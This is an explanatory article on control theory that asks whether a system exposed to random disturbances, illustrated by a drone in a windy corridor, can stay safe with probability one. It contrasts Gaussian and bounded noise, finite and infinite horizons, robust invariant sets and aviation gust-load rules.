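# Can a system exposed to random disturbances be kept safe with probability one?

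## What it means to be safe with probability one

Control theory studies how to steer a changing system, such as an aircraft or a chemical plant, by measuring its behavior and adjusting its inputs. In this field, a system is safe if it never enters a condition that its designers want to rule out, such as a collision or excessive pressure. If everything that acts on the system is predictable, engineers can sometimes prove that it is safe. But most real systems are also subject to disturbances that nobody chooses or foresees, from wind, faulty sensor readings or other drivers. Engineers usually model these disturbances as random, so claims about safety have to be stated in terms of probability. The strongest such claim is that the system stays safe with probability one.

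### A drone in a corridor

Picture a small drone flying along a corridor with the windows open. Its *state* is whatever about its present condition matters for what happens next, here mostly its position and velocity. Many times a second an onboard computer reads the sensors and picks a *control*, in effect a set of rotor speeds. The rule that turns observations into controls is the *policy*. The air then adds a *disturbance*, a gust that the policy did not choose. Counting time in steps, Mestres, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions*, write this as

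$$x_{t+1} = F(x_t, u_t, d_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the state at step $t$, $u_t$ the control, $d_t$ the disturbance and $F$ the physics that combines them.

The *safe set* consists of the states that do not count as failures. For the drone, these are the states in which it is between the walls and touching neither. Leaving the safe set even once is a failure, so a drone that bounces off a wall and flies on has still failed. The *exit time*, written $\tau$, is the first step at which the state is outside the safe set, or infinity if the state never leaves. The *horizon* is the period over which the system must stay safe, either a fixed number of steps or forever. The system is safe if $\tau$ does not fall within the horizon.

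In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained a policy in simulation for a Crazyflie, a hand-sized drone, then used it to fly the real drone in a laboratory at Caltech. The drone has to reach a hover target that moves every five seconds and stay inside an arena, while obstacles drift around and some head straight for it. The policy issues 100 commands a second and each training flight lasts ten seconds, so the horizon is 1,000 steps.

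### Four claims that sound alike

People who call such a drone "safe" may mean any of the following.

- Sure safety: no sequence of disturbances that the model allows leads out of the safe set.
- Almost-sure safety: the probability of never leaving the safe set is exactly one, or $P(\tau = \infty) = 1$.
- Safety with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ over $H$ steps: $P(\tau > H) \ge 1-\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number fixed in advance, say 0.001.
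- Safety with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ for ever: $P(\tau = \infty) \ge 1-\varepsilon$.

Sure safety implies almost-sure safety, which implies safety forever at any $\varepsilon$, which implies safety over any fixed number of steps. None of the converses holds in general.

Most newcomers find the difference between "surely" and "almost surely" odd. If a fair coin is tossed for ever, the chance that the first $n$ tosses are all heads is $2^{-n}$. The chance of heads for ever is no larger than this for any $n$, so it is zero. Yet that sequence is possible. It is exactly as likely as any other single infinite sequence, and one of those sequences will come up. An event can therefore be possible and have probability zero, in which case its opposite has probability one but is not guaranteed.

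A crash happens at a definite step, after finitely many disturbances. Suppose each gust is a coin toss that pushes the drone left or right by a fixed amount, and some run of 20 pushes puts it into the wall. That run has probability $2^{-20}$, about one in a million, which is not zero, so the drone is not almost surely safe. Against disturbances of this kind, a drone that is almost surely safe is therefore also surely safe. The same reasoning applies to Markov decision processes, models with finitely many states and actions in which chance picks the next state. *Limit Synchronization in Markov Decision Processes* (2013) states as a known fact that almost-sure and sure safety coincide in these models.

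Almost sure safety and sure safety can differ when a single disturbance can take a continuum of values. Suppose the policy returns the drone to the middle of the corridor before every gust, with a wall one metre away on each side. Each gust shifts the drone by a distance between −1 and 1 metre, with all distances equally likely. A shift of exactly one metre in either direction makes the drone touch a wall. This can happen at any step, but its probability at each step is zero, so the probability that it ever happens is also zero, even over an endless flight. The drone is therefore almost surely safe but not surely safe. If the walls were slightly farther away, it would be surely safe as well. Such a small change in distance rarely matters in practice, but a proof has to account for it.

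Work on learned policies often uses another measure of safety, which is easy to mistake for a probability of failure. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) describe seven common ways of writing a safety constraint for reinforcement learning, that is, training by trial and reward. One of the most popular caps the *expected* total cost of a flight. If every step outside the safe set adds one point to the cost, the cap limits the average number of unsafe steps. Suppose one policy leaves the safe set for 100 steps in one flight out of a hundred, and another leaves it for a single step in every flight. Both average one unsafe step per flight, but the first policy keeps 99% of flights safe and the second keeps none safe.

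The chance of at least one unsafe step cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, so a tight enough cap on cost also bounds the probability of failure, though this inequality gives no bound in the other direction. The Caltech drone relies on this. Mestres and colleagues report that constraining the probability directly tended to stall learning, possibly because the signal is so sparse, and they trained on a cost instead. They also acknowledge that their experiments do not meet all the assumptions of their theorems, so the drone's good behaviour in flight is evidence for the method, but the guarantee does not cover it.

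### What the noise can do

The *support* of a disturbance is the smallest closed set that contains it with probability one, and it determines which values the model allows. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) states that a value belongs to the support if every ball around it, however small, has positive probability. The support of a die roll is the six numbers on its faces. A disturbance is *bounded* if its support fits inside some finite range, and *unbounded* otherwise.

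Each distribution can be drawn as a graph, with the size of the gust along the bottom and its likelihood as the height. The gusts in the one-metre corridor make a flat-topped block with vertical sides, and the likelihood is zero outside it. A Gaussian, or normal, distribution makes a bell. Its sides never reach zero, so its support is the whole line, but they drop faster and faster. A gust more than 3.5 standard deviations above the average (the standard deviation, σ, measures the typical spread) has a chance of about one in 4,300. For a gust more than 7σ above the average, the chance is about one in 780 billion. Tails that fall this quickly are *light*. A *heavy-tailed* distribution typically has a sharper peak and tails that fall much more slowly. If the chance of a gust falls with the cube of its size, each doubling of the size only divides the chance by eight.

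Real gusts are much closer to this last shape than to the bell curve. *On the statistics of wind gusts* analyses changes in wind speed over four seconds, using measurements taken four times a second at a height of 20 metres on a mast near the North Sea coast at Emden, Germany. A rise of 5.6 metres per second is a 7σ event in those data, and it occurred about a million times more often than a Gaussian with the same spread would predict. A gust that occurred about five times a day would occur once in 500 years under the Gaussian. For changes over three seconds, *Wind Energy and the Turbulent Nature of the Atmospheric Boundary Layer* (2012) puts the underestimate at a factor of ten million, and notes that wind engineers commonly assume Gaussian fluctuations.

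The shape of the distribution also depends on the length of the time step. Lakhal, Sardonia and Bandi (2026), in *Collective and nonlinear structure of wind power correlations*, analysed five years of records from a farm of 80 turbines and found that changes in wind speed over ten minutes have heavy tails, while changes over several hours are much closer to Gaussian. The result for longer intervals doesn't help a drone, which has to withstand changes over the next few seconds.

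These measurements cannot show that wind speed is unbounded, and presumably it is bounded, since the atmosphere holds a finite amount of energy. But the bound is hard to name, because a future gust may exceed the largest one recorded so far. From 1934 the strongest gust on record was 103.3 metres per second, on Mount Washington in New Hampshire. An engineer who took that figure as the limit would have seen no recorded gust exceed it for 62 years. Then in April 1996 a tropical cyclone passed over Barrow Island off Australia, where an instrument measured 113.2 metres per second, the figure that now stands in WMO's *Records of Weather and Climate Extremes* (2025). An expert committee reviewed the instrument data and confirmed the value only years later, as Courtney, Buchan and colleagues (2012) describe.

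### Why the horizon matters

Suppose that at every step, whatever has happened before, the drone has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving the safe set. The chance of surviving $n$ steps is then $(1 - 10^{-6})^n$. At 100 steps a second, the rate of the Caltech policy, this gives:

| Steps | Flying time | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 seconds | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes | 63% |
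| 10,000,000 | 28 hours | 99.995% |
| no limit | for ever | 100% |

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the drone only just meets the third of the four claims for a ten-second flight. Under the same policy and in the same air, it fails the fourth claim for every $\varepsilon$ below one. A safety probability therefore means very little unless the time horizon is also stated.

Mestres and colleagues prove in their 2025 paper that if the risk per step is at most $\delta$ from every safe state, the chance of surviving $H$ steps is at least $(1-\delta)^H$. Designers can work backward from this bound to find how small $\delta$ must be. To guarantee 99.9% safety over a million steps from this bound, they need a risk per step of about one in a billion. No fixed positive $\delta$ gives a guarantee for a flight of unlimited length, because the bound shrinks to zero as $H$ grows.

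If the risk of a crash is the same at every step and above zero, the drone has no chance of flying forever. But if the risk starts at one in a million and halves at every step, the total risk over all time is at most two in a million, so the drone will very probably fly forever. In general, the chance of surviving forever is above zero exactly when the risks at successive steps (each less than one) add up to a finite number.

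### What can differ from case to case

Whether the risk per step can be zero, or at least decrease over time, depends partly on the noise. Gaussian disturbances have unbounded support, so Fushimi, Hoshino and Nishimura (2025), in *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds*, bound the probability of leaving the safe set within a fixed number of steps instead of trying to guarantee safety forever.

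The shape of the safe set also matters. Mestres and colleagues state as a general rule in the 2025 paper that unbounded disturbances make exit certain. This is true if the set has limited size, like the corridor, and the noise keeps its strength. But the rule fails for a drone that only has to avoid one wall in an open field, because the drone can fly away from the wall faster than the gusts tend to carry it back, and so has a positive chance of never touching it.

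Safety with probability one also depends on how strong the control can be, a condition that theorems can leave implicit. *Almost-Sure Safety Guarantees of Stochastic Zero-Control Barrier Functions Do Not Hold* (So, Clark and Fan, 2023) examines guarantees in which the control may grow without limit, and finds that the outcome depends on how quickly the control outgrows the noise. Real rotors have a maximum thrust, so they cannot supply unlimited control.

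Finally, some systems can stop, which limits how long they are at risk. A drone that has landed and switched off is in an *absorbing safe state*, where it can remain forever without further risk. If it always lands after ten minutes, its horizon is 60,000 steps instead of infinite, and with a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the wall at each step, its chance of ever hitting it is about 6%.

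## A controlled system with Gaussian noise is certain to fail in the end

In the corridor with a wall one metre away on each side, a policy that returned the drone to the middle before every gust kept it safe with probability one, because no gust could carry it farther than a metre. Now let the gusts be Gaussian and leave everything else as it was. The model fits on one line:

$$x_{t+1} = f(x_t, u_t) + w_t.$$

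Here $x_t$ is the drone's distance from the middle, $f(x_t,u_t)$ is where the drone would be next in still air, and $w_t$ is a new Gaussian gust at each step, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The drone is safe while $|x_t| \le L\sigma$, so $L$ is the room on each side in standard deviations of the noise. To give the policy every advantage, suppose it knows the state exactly and can set $f(x_t,u_t)$ to any value.

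### The best possible policy

The policy has to fix $f$ before the gust arrives. Wherever it puts $f$, the next state follows a bell curve centred on that point, and the corridor is a window $2L\sigma$ wide under the curve. The window captures most of the probability when the peak sits in its middle, so the best choice at every step is $f = 0$. The drone then leaves the corridor only if the gust exceeds $L\sigma$ in one direction or the other, which has probability

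$$p = 2\Phi(-L),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the chance that a Gaussian variable with mean zero and standard deviation one falls below $z$. Remembering past gusts doesn't help, because each gust is independent of the earlier ones. Every policy therefore runs a risk of at least $p$ at every step it reaches, and

$$P(\tau > K) \le (1-p)^K.$$

The right-hand side shrinks to zero as $K$ grows. Surviving for ever requires surviving $K$ steps for every $K$, so its probability is zero. For the perfectly centring policy the mean time to exit is $1/p$ steps, and no policy has a longer one. At 100 steps a second this gives:

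| $L$ | Chance of exit per step | Mean time to exit | Chance of exit within an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 370 | 3.7 seconds | practically 100% |
| 4 | 1 in 15,800 | 2.6 minutes | practically 100% |
| 5 | 1 in 1.7 million | 4.8 hours | 19% |
| 6 | 1 in 507 million | 59 days | 0.07% |
| 7 | 1 in 390 billion | 124 years | 1 in 1.1 million |
| 8 | 1 in 800 trillion | 255,000 years | 1 in 2.2 billion |
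| 10 | 1 in 6.6 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹³ years | 1 in 1.8 × 10¹⁷ |

At $L = 5$ the risk per step is below one in a million, but the drone takes so many steps that it has less than a 1% chance of lasting a day. The blog post *one in a million is next tuesday* (2004) describes the same problem in software. One explanation for a bug in the DOS 4 operating system required a one-in-a-million coincidence, and the system's architect, Gordon Letwin, replied, "In our business, one in a million is next Tuesday".

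### "Certain to fail" after twenty trillion years

The proof also applies to the last row of the table, where the drone has ten standard deviations of room on each side. That drone will leave the corridor with probability one, but the mean time until it does is about 1,500 times the present age of the universe. A million such drones flying without pause would together produce one exit about every twenty million years. The probability of an exit reaches one only in the limit of infinite time, so the proof implies nothing about the risk over any period an engineer would care about.

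The estimate of twenty trillion years is not very reliable either. If the true $\sigma$ is 25% larger than the designer believed, $L$ is 8 instead of 10 and the mean time drops to 255,000 years. At $L = 6$, a 20% error cuts the mean time from 59 days to five hours. These figures also assume that the Gaussian distribution is accurate far out in its tails. A millionfold error, like the one for 7σ gusts at Emden, would cut the 124 years in the table to about an hour.

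In *Metastable Walking Machines*, Byl and Tedrake (2009) borrow the word *metastable* from physics to describe systems that run for a long time but still fail with probability one. They consider it wrong to call such systems stable and misleading to call them unstable. One of their examples is a rimless wheel with eight spokes, which rolls downhill from spoke to spoke and serves as a crude model of walking. On a constant slope of 8 degrees, it rolls forever. When the slope varies randomly from step to step, with a standard deviation of 1.5 degrees, the wheel takes about 643,600 steps on average before it fails to complete one. Most of these failures happen suddenly, while the wheel is rolling at an ordinary speed.

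Byl and Tedrake also simulated two-legged walkers with no motors. On terrain whose slope had a standard deviation of half a degree, one walker took about 180,000 steps on average before falling, while another, with its mass distributed differently along its legs, took about 20. Both were certain to fall eventually, so the mean time before a fall is much more informative here than the certainty of one.

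The simulations cut the noise off at a fixed distance from the mean, roughly six standard deviations for the wheel. The wheel still fails eventually, even without an infinite tail, because from any speed some sequence of slopes within that limit brings it to a halt.

### The general theorem

Neither the bell curve nor the corridor is essential to the proof. Suppose there is a number $\delta > 0$ such that, from every safe state and under every available control, the chance of leaving the safe set at the next step is at least $\delta$. Then

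$$P(\tau > K) \le (1-\delta)^K,$$

exit is certain, and the mean time to exit is at most $1/\delta$ steps. The argument also works in blocks. If the chance of leaving within the next $m$ steps is always at least $\delta$, the chance of surviving $j$ blocks of $m$ steps is at most $(1-\delta)^j$. A real drone needs this second version, because a gust changes its velocity first and its position a little later, and so does the rimless wheel.

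The same $\delta$ has to work at every state. It is not enough for the risk to be positive at each state, because the system might move through a series of states whose risks shrink towards zero.

With Gaussian noise of constant strength and a safe set of limited size, a common $\delta$ always exists. The safe set fits between two parallel planes perpendicular to any direction in which the noise acts directly. If the planes are a distance $D$ apart and $\sigma$ is now the standard deviation of the noise in that direction, then by the window argument the next state falls outside the region between the planes with probability at least $2\Phi(-D/2\sigma)$. This holds for any control, however strong, because the noise acts after the control.

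Robotics papers usually state the result without proving it. In *Robust Safety under Stochastic Uncertainty with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2023), Cosner, Culbertson and colleagues remark that systems exposed to unbounded disturbances leave a bounded set with probability one over an infinite horizon. Their intuition is that a large enough gust will eventually force the system out in a single step. They cite two earlier works, one of which is a 2012 journal article by Steinhardt and Tedrake. The introduction to its conference version, *Finite-time Regional Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems*, describes a manoeuvre that is stable only near its intended path and is subject to unbounded errors of perception, such as Gaussian ones. Steinhardt and Tedrake write that such a system will eventually be unstable with probability one, but they give no proof, and their theorems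 concern a finite time.

The other source, *Safe Control in the Presence of Stochastic Uncertainties* by Chern, Wang and colleagues (2021), treats systems that move continuously and derives equations for the exact distribution of the exit time. The closest it comes to Cosner's remark is a footnote about a probability that tends to zero "in many cases". As printed, this is the probability of having re-entered the safe set from outside, which can only grow with time, so it is presumably a slip for the probability of staying inside. Neither source proves the remark for systems that move in steps. The remark is true for the systems Cosner and colleagues study, where fresh noise of constant strength is added at every step, but unbounded noise alone is not enough to guarantee it.

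A sharper result holds for Markov processes, in which the next state depends on the past only through the present state. *Characterization and computation of infinite horizon specifications over Markov processes* (2012) calls a set *absorbing* if a process in the set has probability one of still being in it at the next step. The landed drone's safe state is an absorbing set with only one member. A theorem in the survey *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) covers safe sets that are compact, which in ordinary space means closed and of limited size. For such a set, the probability of staying safe for ever is zero from every starting state exactly when the set contains no absorbing set. The result also requires the next state's distribution to vary continuously with the present state, as Wu and colleagues note.

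*Quantitative model-checking of controlled discrete-time Markov processes* (Tkachev, Mereacre and colleagues, 2014) studies systems controlled by a policy, which may use the whole history and choose its controls at random. For failure to be certain in such a system, the safe set must contain no subset in which some policy could keep the state with probability one.

Under constant Gaussian noise no bounded set is absorbing, so the theorem implies that failure is certain, as the corridor calculation did. The theorem also implies that failure is not always certain when a compact safe set contains an absorbing set.

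### Taking the assumptions away

The simplest assumption to drop is that the system runs forever. The probability of staying safe is then positive for every finite mission, though never one. With $L = 6$, the centring policy fails on about one ten-minute flight in 8,400. Under the Gaussian model, a much longer mission needs only a slightly larger $L$. Keeping the risk of failure to 0.1% takes an $L$ of about 5.6 for a ten-minute flight and about 6.7 for a mission a thousand times as long.

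Next, open up the safe set. Fushimi and colleagues point out that obstacle avoidance often calls for safe regions of unlimited extent. Let the drone start at a distance $x_0$ from a single wall and fly away from it by $v$ on average at each step, with Gaussian gusts of standard deviation $\sigma$ added. The average of $\exp(-2vx_t/\sigma^2)$ then stays constant from step to step, because the drift lowers it by exactly as much as the noise raises it. This quantity is at least one when the drone is at or beyond the wall, and a standard inequality gives

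$$P(\text{ever reaching the wall}) \le \exp(-2vx_0/\sigma^2).$$

A drone that starts 10σ from the wall and retreats by half a σ per step has at least a 99.995% chance of never touching it. But if the drone keeps returning to the same distance from the wall instead of using the open space, the risk per step stays constant and it will eventually hit.

Noise that fades can also save a drone in a closed corridor. Let the half-width be a fixed $W$ and let the standard deviation at step $t$ be $\sigma_t$, so that the room on each side, $L_t = W/\sigma_t$, grows. To have a chance of surviving for ever, the drone needs the risks $2\Phi(-L_t)$ to have a finite sum. They fall roughly as $e^{-L_t^2/2}$, so a very slow fading is enough. Take

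$$L_t = \sqrt{2c\,\ln(t+1)}.$$

The risk at step $t$ is then close to $1/t^{c}$, apart from a factor that changes very slowly. The sum of these risks over all steps is finite if $c$ is greater than one and infinite if $c$ equals one. With $c = 2$, the centring policy has a probability of about 0.8 of surviving forever, and most of the risk of failure comes in the first few steps. The noise in this example shrinks by only a third between the end of the first hour and the end of the thousandth year. If the noise were $\sqrt 2$ times larger at every step, $c$ would equal one and the drone would be certain to fail.

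Wind doesn't fade over time in this way, but estimation errors may. The error in the average of $t$ independent measurements shrinks as $1/\sqrt t$, much faster than the example requires.

### Noise that shrinks near the target

The noise may also depend on the state. For example, if a drone's rotors have thrust errors proportional to the commanded thrust, they produce little noise when the drone needs little correction. A common way to bound the chance of failure uses a *supermartingale*, a random quantity whose expected next value, given the past, is never above its present value. Steinhardt and Tedrake, who allow for state-dependent noise, state that for sufficiently smooth dynamics no supermartingale exists unless the noise goes to zero near the point where the system should settle.

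*Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (Cordiano, He and De Schutter, 2026) uses such noise to show that a system can stay safe for ever with positive probability even when the disturbances are unbounded. The paper starts from the fact that a system can leave the safe set for the first time at only one step. The probability of ever leaving is therefore the sum, over all steps $t$, of the probability that $t$ is the first unsafe step. For the system to stay safe for ever with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, this sum must be at most $\varepsilon$.

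Cordiano and colleagues describe this as a requirement that the first-exit probabilities decay "fast enough". The phrase can mislead, because probabilities that decay fast can still have too large a sum. Under constant Gaussian noise, the first-exit probability of the centring policy is $p(1-p)^{t-1}$, which decays exponentially, but these probabilities still sum to one.

Their example is a system that some policy can stabilise in the mean-square sense: the expected squared distance from a target at the origin shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step, up to a constant. In symbols, there are numbers $c \ge 0$ and $0 \le \rho < 1$ with

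$$E\|x_t\|^2 \le c\rho^t\|x_0\|^2.$$

The origin lies in the interior of the safe set, so every unsafe state has a squared distance of at least some $a > 0$. Markov's inequality says that a non-negative quantity reaches $a$ with probability at most its mean divided by $a$. Applying it at each step and adding up the results gives

$$P(\text{ever leaving}) \le \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \frac{E\|x_t\|^2}{a} \le \frac{c\,\|x_0\|^2}{a(1-\rho)}.$$

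If the last expression is at most $\varepsilon$, the system stays safe forever with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. With additive noise of constant variance, the argument fails at the first inequality, because $E\|x_t\|^2$ never falls below that variance and the sum is infinite.

Suppose the control cancels everything except the noise, and the noise is half the present state times a standard Gaussian $\xi_t$, so that $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t\,\xi_t$. The mean square falls by a factor of four at every step, which gives $c = 1$ and $\rho = 0.25$. If the drone starts a tenth of the way from the middle to the wall, the bound on the chance of ever leaving is 1.3%, which is very loose. Using the eighth power of the state instead of the square in the same argument lowers the bound to about one in 59 million.

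Cordiano and colleagues add that a similar argument covers additive noise with decaying variance. The argument is cruder there because it requires the variances to have a finite sum, which rules out the logarithmic decay above. They also say that mean-square stability is neither a stronger nor a weaker condition than bounded noise. For example, a system with small, bounded disturbances that never die down may be completely safe without being mean-square stable.

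This does not make the system safe with probability one from an ordinary starting state. For any positive $\varepsilon$, the inequality guarantees safety with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$ from states close enough to the origin, but its bound on the probability of failure is zero only if $x_0 = 0$ (or in the trivial case $c = 0$, where one step takes the system to the origin without error). In the example, a first gust of more than 20 standard deviations, which has a probability of about one in $10^{88}$, would carry the drone out at once. Only a drone that starts exactly in the middle is safe with probability one, because the noise there is zero and the drone never moves. That single point is the absorbing set that the theorem on Markov processes requires.

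More generally, a system can be kept safe with probability one only if the risk of failure is zero at every step it can reach. Unbounded noise can meet this condition if it vanishes throughout some region where the policy can keep the system, or if it only pushes away from danger, like a wind of unlimited strength that always blows away from a wall. But if unsafe states surround the safe set and the noise doesn't weaken anywhere, safety with probability one is possible only if the disturbances are bounded.

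## A system with bounded disturbances can stay safe for ever, if the bound is true

Consider a drone whose policy removes only a fifth of its distance from the middle of the corridor at each step, before a gust $w_t$ arrives:

$$x_{t+1} = 0.8\,x_t + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le W.$$

If the drone is within $5W$ of the middle, the policy brings it within $4W$ and the gust adds at most $W$, so it ends the step within $5W$. The same argument applies to every later step. If the walls are more than $5W$ from the middle, no sequence of gusts that the model allows can carry the drone into them. This is sure safety over an infinite horizon, and the proof uses no probabilities.

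The interval from $-5W$ to $5W$ is a *robust invariant set*, meaning the system can be kept in it whatever allowed disturbance occurs. It is the smallest such set for this policy, because full-strength gusts in one direction take the drone from the middle to $W$, $1.8W$, $2.44W$ and so on, approaching $5W$. Walls at $4W$ are too close, since eight such gusts carry the drone from the middle to $4.16W$. If the gusts are independent and can come near full strength in either direction, every block of eight steps has at least some fixed positive probability of a crash, and the block argument from the previous section shows that a crash is certain. For linear systems, *Computation of Input Disturbance Sets for Constrained Output Reachability* (2021) cites the general result that an invariant set fits inside the constraints exactly when the smallest one does.

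### Working backwards from the walls

When the policy is still open, the designer wants the largest robust invariant set inside the safe set, since it contains every state from which permanent safety is possible. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, gave the basic method for a finite number of steps. They assume only that each disturbance lies in a known bounded set, and they treat control as a game in which the controller moves first and an adversary, Nature, replies with the worst disturbance. Their recursion starts at the last step and works backwards. If the safe set and the bounds never change, it reads

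$$S_0 = \text{the safe set},$$

$$S_{n+1} = \{x \in S_n : \text{some } u \text{ gives } F(x,u,w) \in S_n \text{ for every allowed } w\}.$$

Each $S_n$ contains the states from which some policy is sure to avoid failure for $n$ steps. If a round removes no states, the remaining set is the largest robust invariant set.

Take a system that runs away without control, like a pole balanced on its end:

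$$x_{t+1} = 1.2\,x_t + u_t + w_t, \qquad |u_t| \le 2W, \quad |w_t| \le W,$$

and call it safe while $|x_t| \le 8W$. To end a step within $8W$ against every gust, the controller has to aim within $7W$. It can take $2W$ off the deviation, so it needs $1.2|x| \le 9W$, or $|x| \le 7.5W$. The next rounds give $7.08W$ and $6.74W$, and the limit is $5W$. At that distance the control only just holds, because the deviation grows to $6W$, the control brings it down to $4W$ and the worst gust returns it to $5W$. If the worst gust were stronger than the control, the sets would shrink to nothing.

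The recursion never reaches $5W$. After 20 rounds the set extends to $5.08W$, and a full gust at its edge takes the state to $5.09W$, outside the set. *Computing Robust Controlled Invariant Sets of Linear Systems* (2016) points out that the intermediate sets are usually not invariant, so a designer who stops early has no policy that is safe for ever. The paper gives an algorithm that approximates the largest invariant set from the inside, using sets that are themselves invariant.

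Bertsekas (1972), in *Infinite-Time Reachability of State-Space Regions by Using Feedback Control*, extended the problem to unlimited time and found that the limit of the sets $S_n$ can include states that are not safe for ever. Suppose an operator fuels a drone once, before take-off, with enough for any whole number of steps they choose, and the drone fails when the fuel runs out. The drone can survive any finite number of steps, so its starting state belongs to every $S_n$, but no fuel load keeps it flying for ever. Bertsekas proved that this cannot happen if the disturbance is additive, the dynamics are continuous, and the safe set and the range of controls are both closed and bounded. He also pointed out that the method needs only the set of possible disturbances, not their probabilities.

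Blanchini's survey *Set invariance in control* (1999) already listed 178 references, and work on computing such sets continues. *The Maximal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions* (Wang and Axehill, 2026) treats stable linear systems whose coefficients may also vary within a given family. It gives an exact condition for the largest set to be non-empty, and conditions under which the recursion stops after a number of rounds that can be bounded in advance.

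Tube-based predictive control is a widely used application. At each step, a computer plans a path some way ahead as if the air were still, and a simple feedback rule keeps the drone near that path. If the rule removes a fifth of the error per step, the error stays within $5W$, so the drone flies inside a tube of that half-width around the planned path. In a corridor with walls at $20W$, the planner keeps the path within $15W$ to leave room for the error. It also has to reserve some control for the feedback.

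### The price of the guarantee

Suppose measured gusts look Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the designer gets a bound by cutting the distribution off at $6\sigma$. By the earlier table, the chance that this cut makes any difference within an hour is only about 0.07%. But the drone that removes a fifth of its error per step stays within $30\sigma$ for ever if the gusts are cut off, whereas it eventually leaves every bounded corridor with probability one if they are not.

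Thirty $\sigma$ on each side is a great deal of room. Independent gusts mostly cancel, and the drone's position settles to a standard deviation of

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{1-0.8^2}} \approx 1.67\,\sigma,$$

so the guaranteed set extends 18 of the position's own standard deviations in each direction. To get even $20\sigma$ from the middle in five steps, the drone would need five gusts in a row at almost full strength in the same direction. Under the ordinary Gaussian model, walls at $11.7\sigma$ would already give a mean time to exit of more than a century.

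The gap between the worst-case error and the typical error widens as the policy corrects errors more slowly. If a fraction $a$ of the error survives each step, worst-case gusts add up to an error of $6\sigma/(1-a)$, while the standard deviation grows only to $\sigma/\sqrt{1-a^2}$. Their ratio is $6\sqrt{(1+a)/(1-a)}$, which is 18 for $a = 0.8$ and about 60 for $a = 0.98$. A slow policy can therefore perform well on average even when its safety can't be guaranteed in a corridor of realistic width.

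### One gust beyond the bound

If a gust breaks the bound, the proof no longer applies, but the drone may well stay safe. In the first system, a drone at distance $x$ from the middle of the corridor stays within $5W$ of the middle as long as the gust towards the nearer wall is at most $5W - 0.8x$. This limit is $5W$ in the middle and $W$ at the edge of the invariant set. If the drone does leave the set and later gusts respect the bound, its distance beyond the edge falls by at least a fifth per step. With the walls at $7W$ instead of $5W$, the drone survives a single gust of up to $3W$ from anywhere in the set, though perhaps not a second one straight afterwards.

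The unstable system recovers much less easily from a gust above the bound. If a gust leaves the state a little beyond $5W$ and full-strength gusts keep pushing outward, the excess grows by a fifth per step, whatever the controller does. Beyond $10W$, the state keeps growing even in still air. One outward gust of more than $6W$ is enough to push the state from the edge of the invariant set past $10W$.

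If each gust exceeds $W$ with probability at most $\delta$, regardless of what happened before, the system stays in the invariant set for $H$ steps with probability at least $(1-\delta)^H$, the same bound as earlier.

### Are real disturbances bounded?

There are strong physical reasons to treat disturbances as bounded. The atmosphere holds a finite amount of energy, a rotor has a maximum thrust, and a sensor's output is limited to its range. Some physical limits are also tight enough to be useful. A digital converter that rounds to the nearest step is wrong by at most half a step as long as the signal stays in range, and a designer can use that bound directly in the recursion.

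Most bounds are either unknown or far too large. A wind sensor that reads from 0 to 60 metres per second cannot be off by more than 60 if the true wind is in the same range, but no drone can fly safely with an error that size. If the bound on the wind is the record gust of 113 metres per second, a hand-sized drone cannot hold its position against it, so the recursion returns the empty set. Even if the bound is true and the analysis correct, this result doesn't help the designer choose a policy. Mestres and colleagues argue that known bounds are uncommon in practice and make controllers too cautious. They prefer models that allow unbounded disturbances, which they say arise naturally with methods such as Kalman filtering, a standard way of estimating a state from noisy measurements.

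The usual Kalman filter has unbounded errors because its model assumes Gaussian noise, which is weak evidence that the physical errors are unbounded. People often justify this assumption with the central limit theorem, which states that the sum of many independent effects, none of them dominant, has nearly a Gaussian distribution. The theorem describes the middle of the distribution but guarantees very little about the tails. For example, the sum of twelve independent numbers, each uniform between 0 and 1, minus six has mean zero and standard deviation one. Programmers once used it as an easily computed substitute for a Gaussian, although it always lies between −6 and 6.

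| Threshold | Chance that the sum exceeds it | Chance under a Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| 1σ | 16.1% | 15.9% |
| 3σ | 1 in 993 | 1 in 741 |
| 5σ | 1 in 479 million | 1 in 3.5 million |
| 6σ | 0 | 1 in a billion |

Here the Gaussian overstates the risk at 5σ by a factor of about 137. For wind gusts at Emden, it understated the risk at 7σ by a factor of a million. Because a Gaussian can fit well near the mean and still make either error, a designer can't use a good fit there to determine whether a bound exists or where to put it.

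### One rule, two models of the air

Aircraft designers still have to work with some model of gusts. The US rule on gust loads for large aircraft, 14 CFR 25.341, requires two models, one of a single gust of fixed size and shape and one of continuous random turbulence. The Federal Aviation Administration's guidance, *Dynamic Gust Loads* (2014), explains how to apply both.

The single gust rises smoothly to a peak over a distance $H$ and falls again over the same distance. Manufacturers calculate the loads for lengths $H$ from 30 to 350 feet, typically 10 to 20 of them, and design for the worst. The peak speed is

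$$U = U_{\text{ref}}\,F_g\,(H/350)^{1/6},$$

where $U_{\text{ref}}$ depends on altitude and $F_g$, which is at most one, allows for how much time the aircraft is likely to spend there. For $U_{\text{ref}}$, a draft from 1999 in FAA's *Continuous Turbulence Loads* (1994) gives 56 feet per second (17 metres per second) at sea level, 44 at 15,000 feet and 20.86 at 60,000 feet. These are equivalent airspeeds, which adjust for the thinner air higher up.

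This gust works like a bound in the calculation, but its size comes from statistics. The reference speeds represent gusts that an aircraft meets about once in 70,000 flight hours. A fleet of 1,000 airliners, each flying 3,500 hours a year, would meet about 50 gusts at least that strong every year.

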